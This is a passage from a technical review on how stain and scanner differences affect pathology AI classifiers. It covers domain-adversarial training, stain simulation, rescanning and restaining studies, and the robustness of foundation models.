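Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images*, describe an early version for pathology, built on the general method DANN. The first layers of the network turn a patch into internal features. One branch uses these features to make the diagnosis, and a second branch, the discriminator, uses them to guess which slide the patch came from. The discriminator learns to guess well, while the shared layers learn to help the diagnosis and hinder the guess. In effect, each round of training changes their weights θ by

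θ ← θ − λ_C ∂L_C/∂θ + αλ_D ∂L_D/∂θ

L_C is the diagnosis loss and L_D is the discriminator's loss. The update lowers L_C, which has the minus sign, and raises L_D, which has the plus sign. λ_C and λ_D set the step sizes, and α grows from 0 to 1 early in training so that useful features can form first.

Lafarge and colleagues tried this on two tasks. For finding dividing cells, they trained on eight breast cancer cases from one laboratory and tested on cases from two others. Color augmentation combined with the discriminator did best, with an F1 score of 0.609. For outlining nuclei, they used images from 18 hospitals, and the test covered organs absent from training. Macenko normalization with the discriminator did best on this task, at 0.851, and adding the discriminator to augmentation lowered the score.

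The second result is an exception to the 2019 conclusion. Lafarge and colleagues suggest that augmentation works better when the training images vary little, because it supplies colors those images lack. Augmentation adds less when the training set already contains colors from many laboratories. But the two experiments also differed in task and in the kind of shift, so they can't confirm this explanation.

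A slide or hospital is only a rough proxy for a stain, since one hospital can produce several shades and two hospitals can produce the same one. *H&E-adversarial network* (Marini, Atzori and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains the second branch to predict the patch's stain vectors, as estimated by Macenko's method, and trains the shared layers to make that prediction fail. The method needs no record of where each image came from.

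For each of two organs, they trained on two sources and tested on outside datasets. The table gives weighted kappa, which measures agreement with pathologists' labels. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Colon, outside data | Prostate, outside data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.424 | 0.052 |
| Macenko normalization | 0.492 | 0.271 |
| Random hue, saturation and brightness | 0.488 | 0.418 |
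| Random stain amounts | 0.498 | 0.312 |
| Discriminator that guesses the source | 0.497 | 0.390 |
| Branch that predicts the stain vectors | 0.532 | 0.474 |

Normalization and augmentation were level on colon tissue, and augmentation was ahead on prostate tissue. Predicting the stain vectors beat both.

Later tests of learned invariance were less favorable. In Yeung and colleagues' comparison, Marini and colleagues' method scored below HED jitter on all four H&E test sets and 0.018 lower overall. On the WILDS split, Gao and colleagues found that DANN did no better than training without augmentation.

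One possible reason for the weaker results is that a network can become robust while still encoding a patch's origin, as the HED jitter results of Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues suggest. Forcing the network to remove information about origin can also remove tumor features that happen to differ between hospitals.

### Benchmarks with many algorithms

Larger benchmarks compare stain augmentation with general-purpose methods for handling new data sources. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compares 28 algorithms by holding out each of five data sources in turn. For each held-out source, each algorithm was run three times with each of three randomly chosen configurations, for a total of 45 runs per algorithm. Adding simple stain augmentation to ordinary training improved performance considerably, but according to the survey, its results apply only to the dataset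 it used.

*Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 30 algorithms and three tasks, with 7,560 runs. Stain augmentation and self-supervised pretraining, which learns from unlabeled images, consistently did better than the other methods. The many runs reduce the effect of chance differences in starting points, but three tasks are a small sample of the problems pathologists face.

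Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, tested whether other methods help a network already trained with stain augmentation. They divided one public collection of oral tissue images into five simulated centers and gave each center a fixed HED recoloring. They trained on four centers and tested on the fifth. Every method included light HED jitter.

| Method added to light HED jitter | Average AUC |
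|---|---|
| Hua and Zhou's combined method | 0.906 |
| Nothing | 0.894 |
| DANN | 0.887 |
| Macenko normalization | 0.865 |

The combined method mixes feature statistics between images, penalizes differing predictions for two recolored versions of a patch, and aligns each class's features across centers. Its lead over the strongest alternatives was not statistically conclusive. Macenko normalization lowered the average, consistent with the 2019 result. But the simulated centers differ only by the kind of HED changes that the jitter makes, so this test favors augmentation.

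Hua and Zhou then tested the trained networks on images from 150 patients at other institutions, taken at a different magnification. Every method, including their own, fell to chance level. They attribute the failure mainly to the change of scale, which alters the apparent size of every nucleus and which recoloring cannot undo.

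## Trained models tested under simulated staining

Schoenpflug and colleagues isolate the effect of staining by testing trained classifiers on slides they have recolored. The tissue stays the same, so any drop in performance must come from the recoloring.

The classifiers detect microsatellite instability (MSI) in colorectal cancer. Cells normally correct copying errors in their DNA, but in some tumors this repair fails and errors build up in microsatellites, which are stretches of repetitive DNA. *SurGen* (Myles, Um and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients whose tumors have high MSI often have a better prognosis and may respond well to immunotherapy. Laboratories find MSI by testing the DNA or by checking whether the repair proteins are present, but a network can also predict it from an H&E slide.

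### Stains measured on real slides

Schoenpflug and colleagues chose which colors to simulate by measuring real ones in the PLISM dataset. Ochi, Komura and colleagues made this dataset at the University of Tokyo and described it in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (2024). They used neighboring tissue sections to make 13 nearly identical slides, each with small samples of 46 human tissues, and stained each slide differently. After trying 64 staining conditions, they kept two for each of six groups of hematoxylin solutions, the ones that made the hematoxylin color most and least like eosin's. The thirteenth condition was their laboratory's routine stain. They imaged every slide with seven slide scanners and six smartphones, and aligned the images.

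Schoenpflug and colleagues left out the smartphone images and the two conditions with overnight hematoxylin. The remaining 11 conditions and seven scanners make 77 combinations. For each one, they estimated the stain vectors with Macenko's method, then computed each stain's intensity and the angle between the hematoxylin and eosin vectors. Intensity is the 95th percentile of a stain's concentration. A small angle means high color similarity between the two stains.

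The table shows the extreme values chosen as targets and the range measured in the test slides, which come from the Scottish SurGen collection.

| Property | Low target | High target | SurGen slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hematoxylin intensity | 0.68 | 3.22 | 0.57–3.10 |
| Eosin intensity | 0.63 | 2.02 | 0.46–2.20 |
| Angle between the stain vectors | 5.0° | 15.9° | 5.1°–23.6° |

These angles are much smaller than the 39 degrees in the earlier worked example, probably because Macenko's method can misidentify a mixture of stains as a pure one. Hong's worst-case training lets each stain vector rotate by up to 20.2 degrees, more than the angle between the dyes at either target.

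At 5 degrees the two dyes are hard to tell apart by hue. Pure hematoxylin and pure eosin, each at a concentration of 1, then differ by at most 8% in the light they transmit in any color channel. At 15.9 degrees the difference can reach 24%.

Some SurGen slides lie outside the simulated range, most clearly in the angle. Differences between scanner models can't explain this, because Myles and colleagues digitized every slide on one type of ZEISS scanner. But the SurGen and PLISM values aren't quite comparable. Each PLISM value is a median over many tissues, which reduces the effect of unusual patches, whereas each SurGen value comes from ten patches of a single slide.

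### How the simulation recolors a slide

The simulation works like Macenko normalization with an extreme template, except that it changes only the intensities or only the stain vectors. To change intensity, the software rescales both stains to the target's intensities and keeps the slide's stain vectors, which it estimates from ten patches. To change color similarity, it substitutes the target's stain vectors and keeps the slide's intensities. The software reduces any pixel residual above 0.1 to 1% of its value to avoid unrealistic colors.

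Suppose a slide has a hematoxylin intensity of 1.5 and an eosin intensity of 1.0. With the worked example's stain vectors, the low-intensity target changes the light purple pixel (169, 124, 207) to pale lilac (211, 175, 231), and the high-intensity target changes it to deep violet (106, 57, 164).

The simulation gives every test slide the same intensities or the same stain vectors, so it removes differences between the slides as well as moving them all toward an extreme. Removing the differences could help a classifier while the shift harms it, which complicates the results.

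### The 306 classifiers

In each classifier, a frozen encoder turns every patch into a list of features. A small network then weights the patches and combines their features into one MSI score for the slide.

Schoenpflug and colleagues trained 300 of these small networks on 600 slides from TCGA, a public American collection. They built 100 on each of three pathology foundation models, UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2. To imitate the variety of classifiers a hospital might receive, they varied the random starting point, one training setting and the split between training and validation patients, and left out up to ten of the contributing institutions.

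The study also tested six published classifiers that use two older encoders, CTransPath and RetCCL. The 306 classifiers therefore depend on only five encoders, so the results are better evidence about differences between classifiers that share an encoder than about encoders in general.

They trained their 300 classifiers without stain augmentation or normalization, reasoning that these have less influence when the encoder is frozen. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive such classifiers are to staining, but not whether training with random or worst-case perturbation would have made them less sensitive.

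The test set contains 738 patients. Only 79 of the 843 patients in the full collection had MSI, so every AUC depends on a small number of positive cases. The best classifier on the original slides had an AUC of 0.911 (95% confidence interval 0.869 to 0.950).

### Small typical changes and a few large ones

On the original slides, AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Schoenpflug and colleagues then computed each classifier's AUC under all five conditions, meaning the original slides and the four simulations, and measured its robustness as

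R = highest AUC − lowest AUC

A smaller R means a steadier classifier. R ranged from 0.007 to 0.079.

The table gives the change in AUC from the original slides, in points of 0.01. The "top ten" are the classifiers with an original AUC above 0.90 and an R below 0.03.

| Condition | Classifiers that did best here | Median change, all 306 | Worst change, all 306 | Median change, top ten | Worst change, top ten |
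|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original slides | 65 | – | – | – | – |
| Low intensity | 30 | −0.50 | −4.50 | −0.46 | −1.08 |
| High intensity | 127 | +0.12 | −4.36 | +0.50 | −0.37 |
| Low color similarity | 51 | −0.07 | −3.17 | +0.24 | −0.20 |
| High color similarity | 33 | −0.57 | −7.78 | −0.32 | −1.87 |

The typical effect is small. No median change exceeds 0.6 points, and only the interval for low intensity excludes zero (−1.13 to −0.05). In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, some networks trained without color augmentation had an AUC of 0.177 at Utrecht. Much of the difference probably comes from the encoders, which were trained on very large collections of slides. Other possible reasons are that the small networks were trained on slides from many institutions and that combining patches into one score per slide can average out errors. The tasks also differ, so the comparison is rough.

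However, the classifier a hospital deploys may do worse than the median. One classifier lost 7.78 points under high color similarity, and under every condition, at least one classifier lost more than 3 points.

Low intensity and high color similarity lowered the median most, and both reduce the contrast between nuclei and their surroundings. High intensity increases that contrast, and 127 classifiers did best with it. The original slides were best for 65 classifiers, close to the roughly 61 expected if all five conditions were equally likely to be best, so they had almost no advantage over recolored ones.

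R counts gains and losses in AUC alike. One of the top ten classifiers, built on H-Optimus-1, rose from an AUC of 0.904 on the original slides to 0.920 under high intensity. The top two H-Optimus-1 classifiers have an R between 0.020 and 0.024, so most of this one's apparent instability is an improvement. For a hospital choosing a classifier when its current staining works well, the largest drop from the original AUC would be more useful than R.

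### Accuracy and steadiness

More accurate classifiers tended to be slightly more robust. Across all 306 classifiers, the correlation between original AUC and R was −0.28 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.17). The correlation is negative because a high R means a less robust classifier, although Schoenpflug and colleagues call R "robustness".

Their preprint of March 2026 gives two values for this correlation, −0.22 in the abstract and −0.28 in the main text. The journal version of August 2026 gives −0.28 in both places. Differences in accuracy would account for only 5% or 8% of the variation in R, so with either value a developer can't assume that the most accurate classifier is also steady.

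The correlation was stronger among the classifiers built on UNI2-h (−0.51) and Virchow2 (−0.36), and weak among those built on H-Optimus-1 (−0.14, with an interval that includes zero). The classifiers in each group share a frozen encoder, so differences between them must come from training the small network. Developers could therefore train several small networks on the same encoder and keep one that is accurate and steady.

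Seven of the top ten classifiers use UNI2-h, two use H-Optimus-1 and one uses CTransPath. The UNI2-h classifiers had the smallest R, between 0.009 and 0.013. Schoenpflug and colleagues argue that R separates the leading classifiers better than AUC does, because its confidence intervals are narrower. But the typical interval for these UNI2-h classifiers is 0.019 wide, which is larger than their R. Schoenpflug and colleagues also picked the top ten using the same 738 patients, so chance probably helped some of these classifiers, and their R may be higher on new patients.

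The CTransPath classifier ranked among the top three for both accuracy and steadiness, although other researchers had found its encoder less robust than newer ones. Its developers had trained the second stage on slides from over 13,000 patients. The larger training set may have made up for the weaker encoder, though the second stage also had a different design.

### Encoder rankings depend on the test

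None of the top ten uses Virchow2. Schoenpflug and colleagues had not expected this, because earlier studies had found Virchow2 more robust than UNI2-h. Two later studies that used PLISM directly also conflict with this result.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which is closer to the new result, reports how often an encoder's features pick out the matching patch among 256 candidates from another condition. UNI2-h succeeded 94% of the time when only the scanner changed and 76% when only the stain changed, while Virchow2 succeeded 85% and 70% of the time. *DistillPath* (Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva, 2026) instead measured how consistently encoders represent matched tissue, and scored Virchow2 higher, at 0.447 compared with 0.333 for UNI2-h.

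In the first of these studies, matching was harder across stains than across scanners for all seven encoders, but that doesn't prove that staining affects them more. A laboratory can scan one section seven times but needs a new section for each stain, so the patches in a stain pair contain slightly different cells as well as different colors.

PLISM can also supply training images. Ochi and colleagues pretrained a small network on it, then trained only a linear classifier on top and tested the model on pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals. The model did better than one pretrained on ordinary photographs, but HED-light augmentation brought the photograph-pretrained model to a comparable score. On this test, real variation in staining and scanning had no clear advantage over random jitter.

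### Staining protocol or scanner?

A laboratory must know where color variation comes from to keep its colors within a safe range. Schoenpflug and colleagues compared the spread between staining conditions with the spread between scanners. The table gives the average standard deviations from the journal version of their paper.

| Property | Between staining conditions | Between scanners |
|---|---|---|
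| Angle between the stain vectors | 3.7° | 1.9° |
| Hematoxylin intensity | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Eosin intensity | 0.25 | 0.28 |

On these figures, the difference in color between the dyes depends mainly on the staining protocol, while intensity depends slightly more on the scanner.

The preprint has the same six numbers with the two columns swapped. Schoenpflug and colleagues concluded there that hematoxylin intensity depended mostly on the protocol, and the angle and eosin intensity mostly on the scanner. The preprint's numbers contradict the conclusion about eosin, whose intensity had a spread of 0.28 between staining conditions and 0.25 between scanners. In the journal version, the text matches all three pairs of numbers.

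Another reason to trust the later version is that Ochi and colleagues chose PLISM's staining conditions for their extreme angles, so the angle should vary a lot between conditions. This selection also means that the 3.7 degrees probably overstates how much the angle varies between ordinary laboratories.

The small differences in intensity are less reliable. Each staining condition has only one slide, so any accidental difference in section thickness or dye uptake counts as an effect of the protocol. Four of the seven scanners also come from one manufacturer, Hamamatsu, and may resemble one another more than a typical mix of scanners would.

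In their own analysis, Ochi and colleagues found instead that the imaging device accounted for more of the variation in hue, and staining for more of the variation in saturation and brightness. But they included the smartphones, whose hues differed more from the scanners' than the scanners' did from one another, so this result doesn't show whether the same is true for slide scanners alone.

Schoenpflug and colleagues recommend that laboratories measure the stains on their routine slides, test classifiers at the edges of that range and adjust the staining protocol if necessary. Changing a protocol costs far less than replacing a scanner, so the advice is sensible even if the exact split is uncertain. Their PLISM targets come from a single laboratory, and slides like those Khan and colleagues collected from 66 laboratories could provide a wider set.

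### What the simulation leaves out

Recoloring can show that staining causes a change in performance, which a comparison between hospitals can't, but the original slides are an imperfect control. They vary in staining, while the recolored slides match in either intensity or color. The originals also keep residual colors that the simulation partly removes. Recoloring every slide toward an average stain instead of an extreme one would show how much these side effects contribute.

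It is also uncertain how closely the simulated slides resemble real ones. Researchers could check this directly with PLISM by using the software to recolor a patch from one staining condition to match another, then comparing the result with the patch that Ochi and colleagues actually stained that way.

Real staining protocols change several properties at once, whereas the simulation changes either intensity or color similarity. In PLISM, the conditions with similar dye colors were also darker, with a median hematoxylin intensity of 2.10 versus 1.58 for those with distinct colors. In the simulation, high similarity lowered the median AUC and high intensity raised it slightly. The two effects might partly cancel on a real slide, or they might interact in ways that separate tests can't detect.

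The simulation doesn't change sharpness, compression or focus, so a classifier with a small R could still fail on a new scanner. Testing for that requires scanning the same slides again.

R is not a worst-case result, even within the stain model. The study either raises or lowers both stain intensities together with the angle fixed, or changes the colors with the intensities fixed. It therefore tests none of the eight combinations that set hematoxylin intensity, eosin intensity and the angle each to its low or high target. A classifier might do worst with pale hematoxylin and dark eosin, or at some point between the extremes, so apart from chance variation, R can only underestimate how much AUC varies over the full range. A search guided by the classifier's loss would probably find larger drops, but it would require running the encoder on every slide again for each new color. The study already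 took 444 hours of GPU time, including training.

Because R is based on AUC, it also does not detect shifts in the scores, as Schoenpflug and colleagues caution. A hospital that uses a fixed cutoff would have to check for those shifts separately.

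## The same tissue restained or rescanned

Recoloring software reproduces only the differences its developers build into it. Scanning one glass slide on several scanners changes color, sharpness, noise, compression and resolution together, while the tissue and dye stay the same. To vary the staining, researchers can have different laboratories stain neighboring sections from one tissue block. These experiments are the most direct test of whether robustness to simulated color carries over to real changes, because they need no model of staining or scanning.

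Restained or rescanned slides also let researchers check whether each patient's diagnosis changes. Suppose a classifier sorts slides from 100 patients, one slide each, into healthy and cancerous, and is right on 90 of them with each of two scanners. It may misjudge the same ten slides both times or a different ten each time. In the second case, the diagnosis of 20 patients depends on the scanner, although accuracy is 90% on both.

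### Stable averages and changing predictions

Average performance often changes little between scanners. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports mean Dice scores (the overlap between predicted and true outlines) of 82.9% to 84.6% on one group of slides scanned with five machines. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, the AUC of classifiers built on each of two encoders differed by less than 0.01 between two scanners. Macenko normalization lowered the AUC by 0.05 for one encoder and 0.07 for the other, so recoloring can reduce performance when the change of scanner caused little average loss.

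In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines and compared 14 frozen encoders. They used public American slides to train small classifiers on each encoder's output to predict tumor grade and the status of three receptors that guide treatment. AUC was mostly similar across scanners.

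To measure whether individual predictions also stayed the same, they treated the scanners as five raters and computed Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P is the share of scanner pairs that give a slide the same class, averaged over all slides, and P_e is the share expected by chance. The values ranged from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 predicting the receptor HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 predicting the estrogen receptor.

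Kappa is hard to interpret when one class is rare, and only 8.8% of these patients were HER2-positive. If a classifier called 8.8% of slides positive on every scanner, chance agreement would be 84%, and a kappa of 0.4 would mean that its calls agreed for 90% of scanner pairs. But a slide called positive on one scanner would be called positive on another only 45% of the time.

The predicted probabilities also shifted systematically between scanners, even where the ranking of patients stayed largely the same. A hospital could correct some of this shift by setting a separate cutoff for each scanner, but would need labeled slides to do so.

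The encoders' features changed as well. Thiringer and colleagues took each slide's features from one scanner and searched for the most similar slide from another. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, CONCHv1.5 found the same slide 81.8% of the time and Phikon-v2 25.8%. Between two scanners of the same Hamamatsu model, every encoder matched the slides almost perfectly, so the failures come from differences between scanner models rather than from rescanning itself.

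Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, measured how much classifier scores vary between scanners. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines and trained classifiers on top of five encoders to predict a mutation in the gene EGFR. For each specimen, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the classifier's raw scores across scanners divided by the absolute value of their mean. Its average over specimens was 0.32 to 0.45, depending on the encoder.

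They also rescanned the specimens on one of the six machines at half the magnification. The coefficient between the two magnifications was 0.12 to 0.17, or 28% to 41% of the same encoder's figure for scanners. A change in resolution can therefore change predictions even when the machine and its color processing stay the same.

The coefficient exaggerates changes near the decision boundary, where the mean score is close to zero, so a few uncertain specimens can dominate the average. For example, raw scores of 0 and 0.2 (probabilities of 50% and 55%) give a coefficient of 1, while scores of 2.0 and 2.2 (88% and 90%) give 0.05.

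Predictions don't always vary this much. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) scanned 339 biopsy slides from the Kurdistan region of Iraq on three machines, including a low-cost compact one, and graded the cancers with three models. Weighted kappa between scanners averaged 0.956 for a network trained specifically for this task, 0.905 for a classifier built on UNI and 0.929 for one built on Virchow2. Most slides kept their grade, and most of the others moved by one step.

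Two features of the study help explain the high agreement. The weights are quadratic, so on a scale from benign to grade 5, a one-step change counts only 1/25 as much as a change from one end to the other. The team also rescanned slides by hand when the automatic focus failed, which removed some of the blur that a busy laboratory might leave in its scans.

### SCORPION and stain-style augmentation

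These comparisons don't show whether random color changes during training make predictions steadier. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *SCORPION*. They scanned 48 H&E slides on five machines from four manufacturers. Software aligned the scans by matching landmarks and applying an affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch and shear an image. They then cut ten regions from each slide, each 800 micrometers wide, giving 480 regions and, across the five scanners, 2,400 patches.

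The task was to outline cancer and the supporting tissue around it. Let A and B be the areas that a network marks in two scans of the same region. Their consistency is

Dice(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Five scanners make ten pairs, and Ryu and colleagues report both the average over the pairs and the lowest pair.

Their training method, SimCons, doesn't need paired scans. It recolors each training patch at random and minimizes

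loss(F(x), y) + λ × Dice loss(F(x), F(x′))

where F is the network, x the original patch, y its correct outline and x′ the recolored patch. The second term is a consistency loss like Yeung and colleagues'.

They trained on other slides, scanned with two of the five machines, and repeated every experiment five times. The last column below gives the Dice score against hand-drawn outlines on a separate test set, scanned with the same two machines.

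| Random changes in training | Average consistency | Lowest pair | Dice against true outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style changes | 84.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | 86.8 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| The same, with SimCons | 89.6 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| RandStainNA | 88.5 | 81.9 | 80.6 |
| RandStainNA, with SimCons | 90.2 | 84.9 | 81.8 |
| Frequency mixing | 88.1 | 82.0 | 80.3 |
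| Frequency mixing, with SimCons | 90.3 | 85.4 | 82.1 |

RandStainNA alone closed 24% of the distance between the baseline and perfect agreement, and SimCons raised this to 35%. Augmentation changed accuracy much less than it changed consistency, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of its benefit.

About two-thirds of the disagreement remained even with the best method. Every network, including the baseline, trained with random amounts of blur and noise, so these don't fully explain what remained. Some of it may come from misaligned images rather than from the predictions. If the alignment is off by 2 micrometers, the two outlines of a 20-micrometer-wide strand of tissue overlap with a Dice score of only 0.90, even when both are correct. Scanning each slide twice on one machine would show how much agreement is achievable.

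Consistency isn't enough by itself, though. Ryu and colleagues found that it kept rising with λ, while accuracy fell once λ passed 0.3.

### Separating color from focus

*CNN stability training improves robustness to scanner and IHC-based image variability* (Miranda Ruiz, Lahrmann and colleagues, 2023) allows a more direct comparison of color and sharpness. The team trained networks to tell epithelium from other tissue in small tiles from cervical slides. The slides had an antibody stain that turns the protein p16 brown, over a hematoxylin background. All the training images came from one Hamamatsu scanner. For testing, the team scanned 24 other slides on that machine and two newer Hamamatsu models, then rescanned them on the original machine with the lens 5 to 20 micrometers out of focus.

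The method, stability training, resembles SimCons. It adds a penalty, weighted by α, for the difference between the probabilities predicted for a tile and for a distorted copy of it. The table gives AUCs for α = 1. "Color" here means small random changes in red, blue, brightness and contrast.

| Training | Original scanner | NanoZoomer XR | NanoZoomer S360 | Out of focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0.986 | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.919 |
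| Ordinary augmentation, color | 0.987 | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.916 |
| Stability training, color | 0.986 | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.901 |
| Stability training, color and mild blur | 0.985 | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.921 |
| Stability training, stronger color and blur | 0.978 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.940 |

Ordinary color augmentation recovered 41% of the AUC lost on the XR and 43% on the S360, but none of the AUC lost on the out-of-focus scans. Adding mild blur to stability training raised the AUC by a further 0.021 on the XR and 0.031 on the S360, which suggests that part of the scanner gap comes from differences in sharpness. Stronger distortions raised the AUC on out-of-focus scans, but it was still well below the AUC on sharp images. Each row describes a single model, so differences of about 0.01 may be due to chance.

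The measured loss from poor focus is probably an underestimate because the software discarded very blurred tiles before testing. This left 9,792 epithelium tiles in the out-of-focus set, compared with 12,601 in the original set.

Miranda Ruiz and colleagues conclude that stability training works better than ordinary augmentation, but the comparison is uneven. When ordinary augmentation included the mild blur, AUC on the original scanner fell to 0.839. They then divided the blur width by 255 in the remaining augmentation models, which leaves almost no blur. In the one matched comparison, with color changes only, ordinary augmentation did better on all six test sets.

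The other two test sets contained neighboring sections scanned on the original machine but stained with antibodies that mark immune cells instead of p16. The undistorted network reached AUCs of 0.984 and 0.974 on them. Changing which structures turned brown therefore hurt performance less than switching to another scanner from the same manufacturer, although the same laboratory stained all the slides.

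### Correcting a scanner's colors

A developer can also correct scanner color by calibrating the scanner. Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, used a glass slide with dyed patches of known color. The laboratory scans the slide, software compares the recorded colors with the true ones, and the resulting profile converts that scanner's images to standard colors. The procedure doesn't change sharpness or staining.

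They trained a network to detect and grade prostate cancer on images from one scanner, then tested it on slides from three hospitals, each with a different scanner. The table compares results with and without calibration of both training and test images. Kappa measures agreement with pathologists' grades.

| Hospital | AUC before | AUC after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.354 | 0.738 |
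| Aarhus | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.423 | 0.452 |
| Stavanger | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0.439 | 0.619 |

Calibration hardly changed how well the network ranked slides by probability of cancer, but it greatly improved grading at two hospitals. At Stavanger, the share of cancers detected at the chosen cutoff rose from 51.8% to 90.4%. This fits Thiringer and colleagues' finding that scanners shift probabilities more than they change rankings, and suggests that color causes a good part of that shift.

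The benefit was smaller for a classifier built on UNI, whose kappa rose from 0.547 to 0.670 at Stavanger and by less than 0.04 elsewhere. Macenko normalization, which estimates color from the tissue instead of measuring it, lowered the original network's kappa at Stavanger to 0.281. Ji and colleagues didn't rescan slides on a second machine, so they couldn't measure how much of the scanner effect remained after calibration.

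### One tissue block, thirty laboratories

Restaining experiments are rarer. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose one patient for each of 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumor (sarcomas and growths that resemble them). They cut serial sections from each patient's tissue block and sent one section per block to each of 30 British hospital laboratories, which stained them with their usual H&E protocols. The team scanned the returned slides on three machines, producing 1,243 images.

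They used Vahadane's method to estimate stain vectors from these images, and the vectors grouped mainly by scanner rather than by laboratory. Schoenpflug and colleagues had found that the angle between the two stain vectors depends more on the staining protocol than on the scanner. Both findings can be true because a scanner's color cast can turn both vectors in the same direction without changing the angle between them.

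The encoders' features followed a similar pattern. UNI2-h features grouped by tumor type and, within each type, by scanner. The features of TITAN, which describes a whole slide at once, showed little grouping by scanner. Neither model's features grouped visibly by laboratory. Chai and colleagues take the separation by tumor type as a sign that the models capture biology. But each type came from a single block, so the models may instead have recognized the same piece of tissue.

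These results concern color and features and don't measure how often a diagnosis changes when another laboratory stains the tissue. Chai and colleagues measured accuracy in two other experiments. To test the effect of changing scanners, they took eight cases per tumor type, all stained at one hospital, and scanned them on the three machines. They trained a separate classifier on each machine's images and tested all of them on 280 slides from the Aperio scanner. Classifiers trained on Aperio images did best overall. Classifiers built on CONCHv1.5, Virchow and PRISM were noticeably less accurate when the training images came from another machine, while the accuracy of those built on TITAN and UNI2-h stayed high.

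The staining test used 813 slides from other patients, stained at many hospitals and scanned on an Aperio scanner. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 tumor types.

| Model | Slides from the training laboratory | Slides from many laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI2-h | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 46.6% |

Adding 121 slides from outside laboratories to the training set significantly improved UNI2-h, ResNet-50 and two other models, but not TITAN or Virchow. The patients also differ between the two columns, so staining may not account for the whole drop. Nor can the study support its conclusion that scanners are a dominant source of lost performance, because it never measured the two effects on the same cases. The 1,243 restained images would allow that comparison, but they come from only 14 patients.

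### Limits of paired images

Rescanning can't test everything that changes between hospitals. Hou and Huang (2026) point out in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* that rescanning a finished slide leaves out differences in staining, cutting and preparation. Rescanning also keeps the patients the same, so a classifier whose predictions agree across five scanners could still fail at a hospital that treats different cancers.

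The datasets contain far fewer slides or patients than images. SCORPION's 2,400 patches come from 48 slides, and Thiringer and colleagues' 1,920 images come from 384 patients at one hospital. Most of the studies use three to six scanners, often several from the same manufacturer.

Restained sections, like those in PLISM, also contain slightly different cells. Chai and colleagues cut theirs 4 micrometers thick, so 30 consecutive sections span 120 micrometers, several times the width of a typical cell. A small tumor feature could be present in the first section and missing from the last. Staining sections from both ends of the block in one laboratory would show how much predictions vary because of differences in the tissue alone.

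## Hospital differences in pathology foundation models

Comparisons between hospitals can use many more slides than restaining and rescanning experiments, but they mix several causes of variation. Researchers have recently used these comparisons to test pathology foundation models. If pretraining on huge slide collections had made these models insensitive to stain color, developers would no longer need to perturb it.

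There is some reason to expect this, since CLIP did well at the WILDS test hospital even without stain augmentation. However, *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found that the features of all nine pathology encoders it tested revealed where a slide came from. The study used lung cancer slides from five sources in TCGA, the public American collection, and lymph-node slides from Radboud and Utrecht. For each encoder, simple classifiers were trained to predict a patch's source from its features alone, then tested on other patients.

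A linear classifier identified the hospital almost every time on the lymph nodes. On the lung slides, where guessing would give about 20% accuracy, it was right over 90% of the time for most encoders. Reinhard and Macenko normalization lowered accuracy only modestly, and for most encoders it stayed above 97% on the lymph nodes and above 80% on the lung slides. If stain color were the only clue to the hospital, successful normalization should have brought accuracy close to guessing, so either the normalizers left some color differences behind or the encoders also used something else.

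### Counting neighbors

Patches that an encoder represents similarly have features that lie close together. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used this to compare the influence of tissue and hospital. For every patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbors and computed the Robustness Index,

R = (neighbors with the same cancer type) / (neighbors from the same medical center)

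with both counts summed over all patches. An index above 1 means that neighbors share a cancer type more often than a center.

The same formula works for tumor and healthy tissue. Suppose a tumor patch from hospital A has ten neighbors, and three encoders, X, Y and Z, arrange them differently.

| Encoder | Tumor, hospital A | Tumor, hospital B | Healthy, hospital A | Healthy, hospital B | Index |
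|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8/4 = 2 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10/10 = 1 |

de Jong and colleagues applied the index to ten foundation models, using 2,000 TCGA patches of five cancer types from five centers. They also trained logistic regressions to predict the cancer type and the center from the features. The table shows six of the models. (The accuracies for Virchow and Virchow2 use the shorter of two available feature lists.)

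| Encoder | Robustness Index | Accuracy, cancer type | Accuracy, center |
|---|---|---|---|
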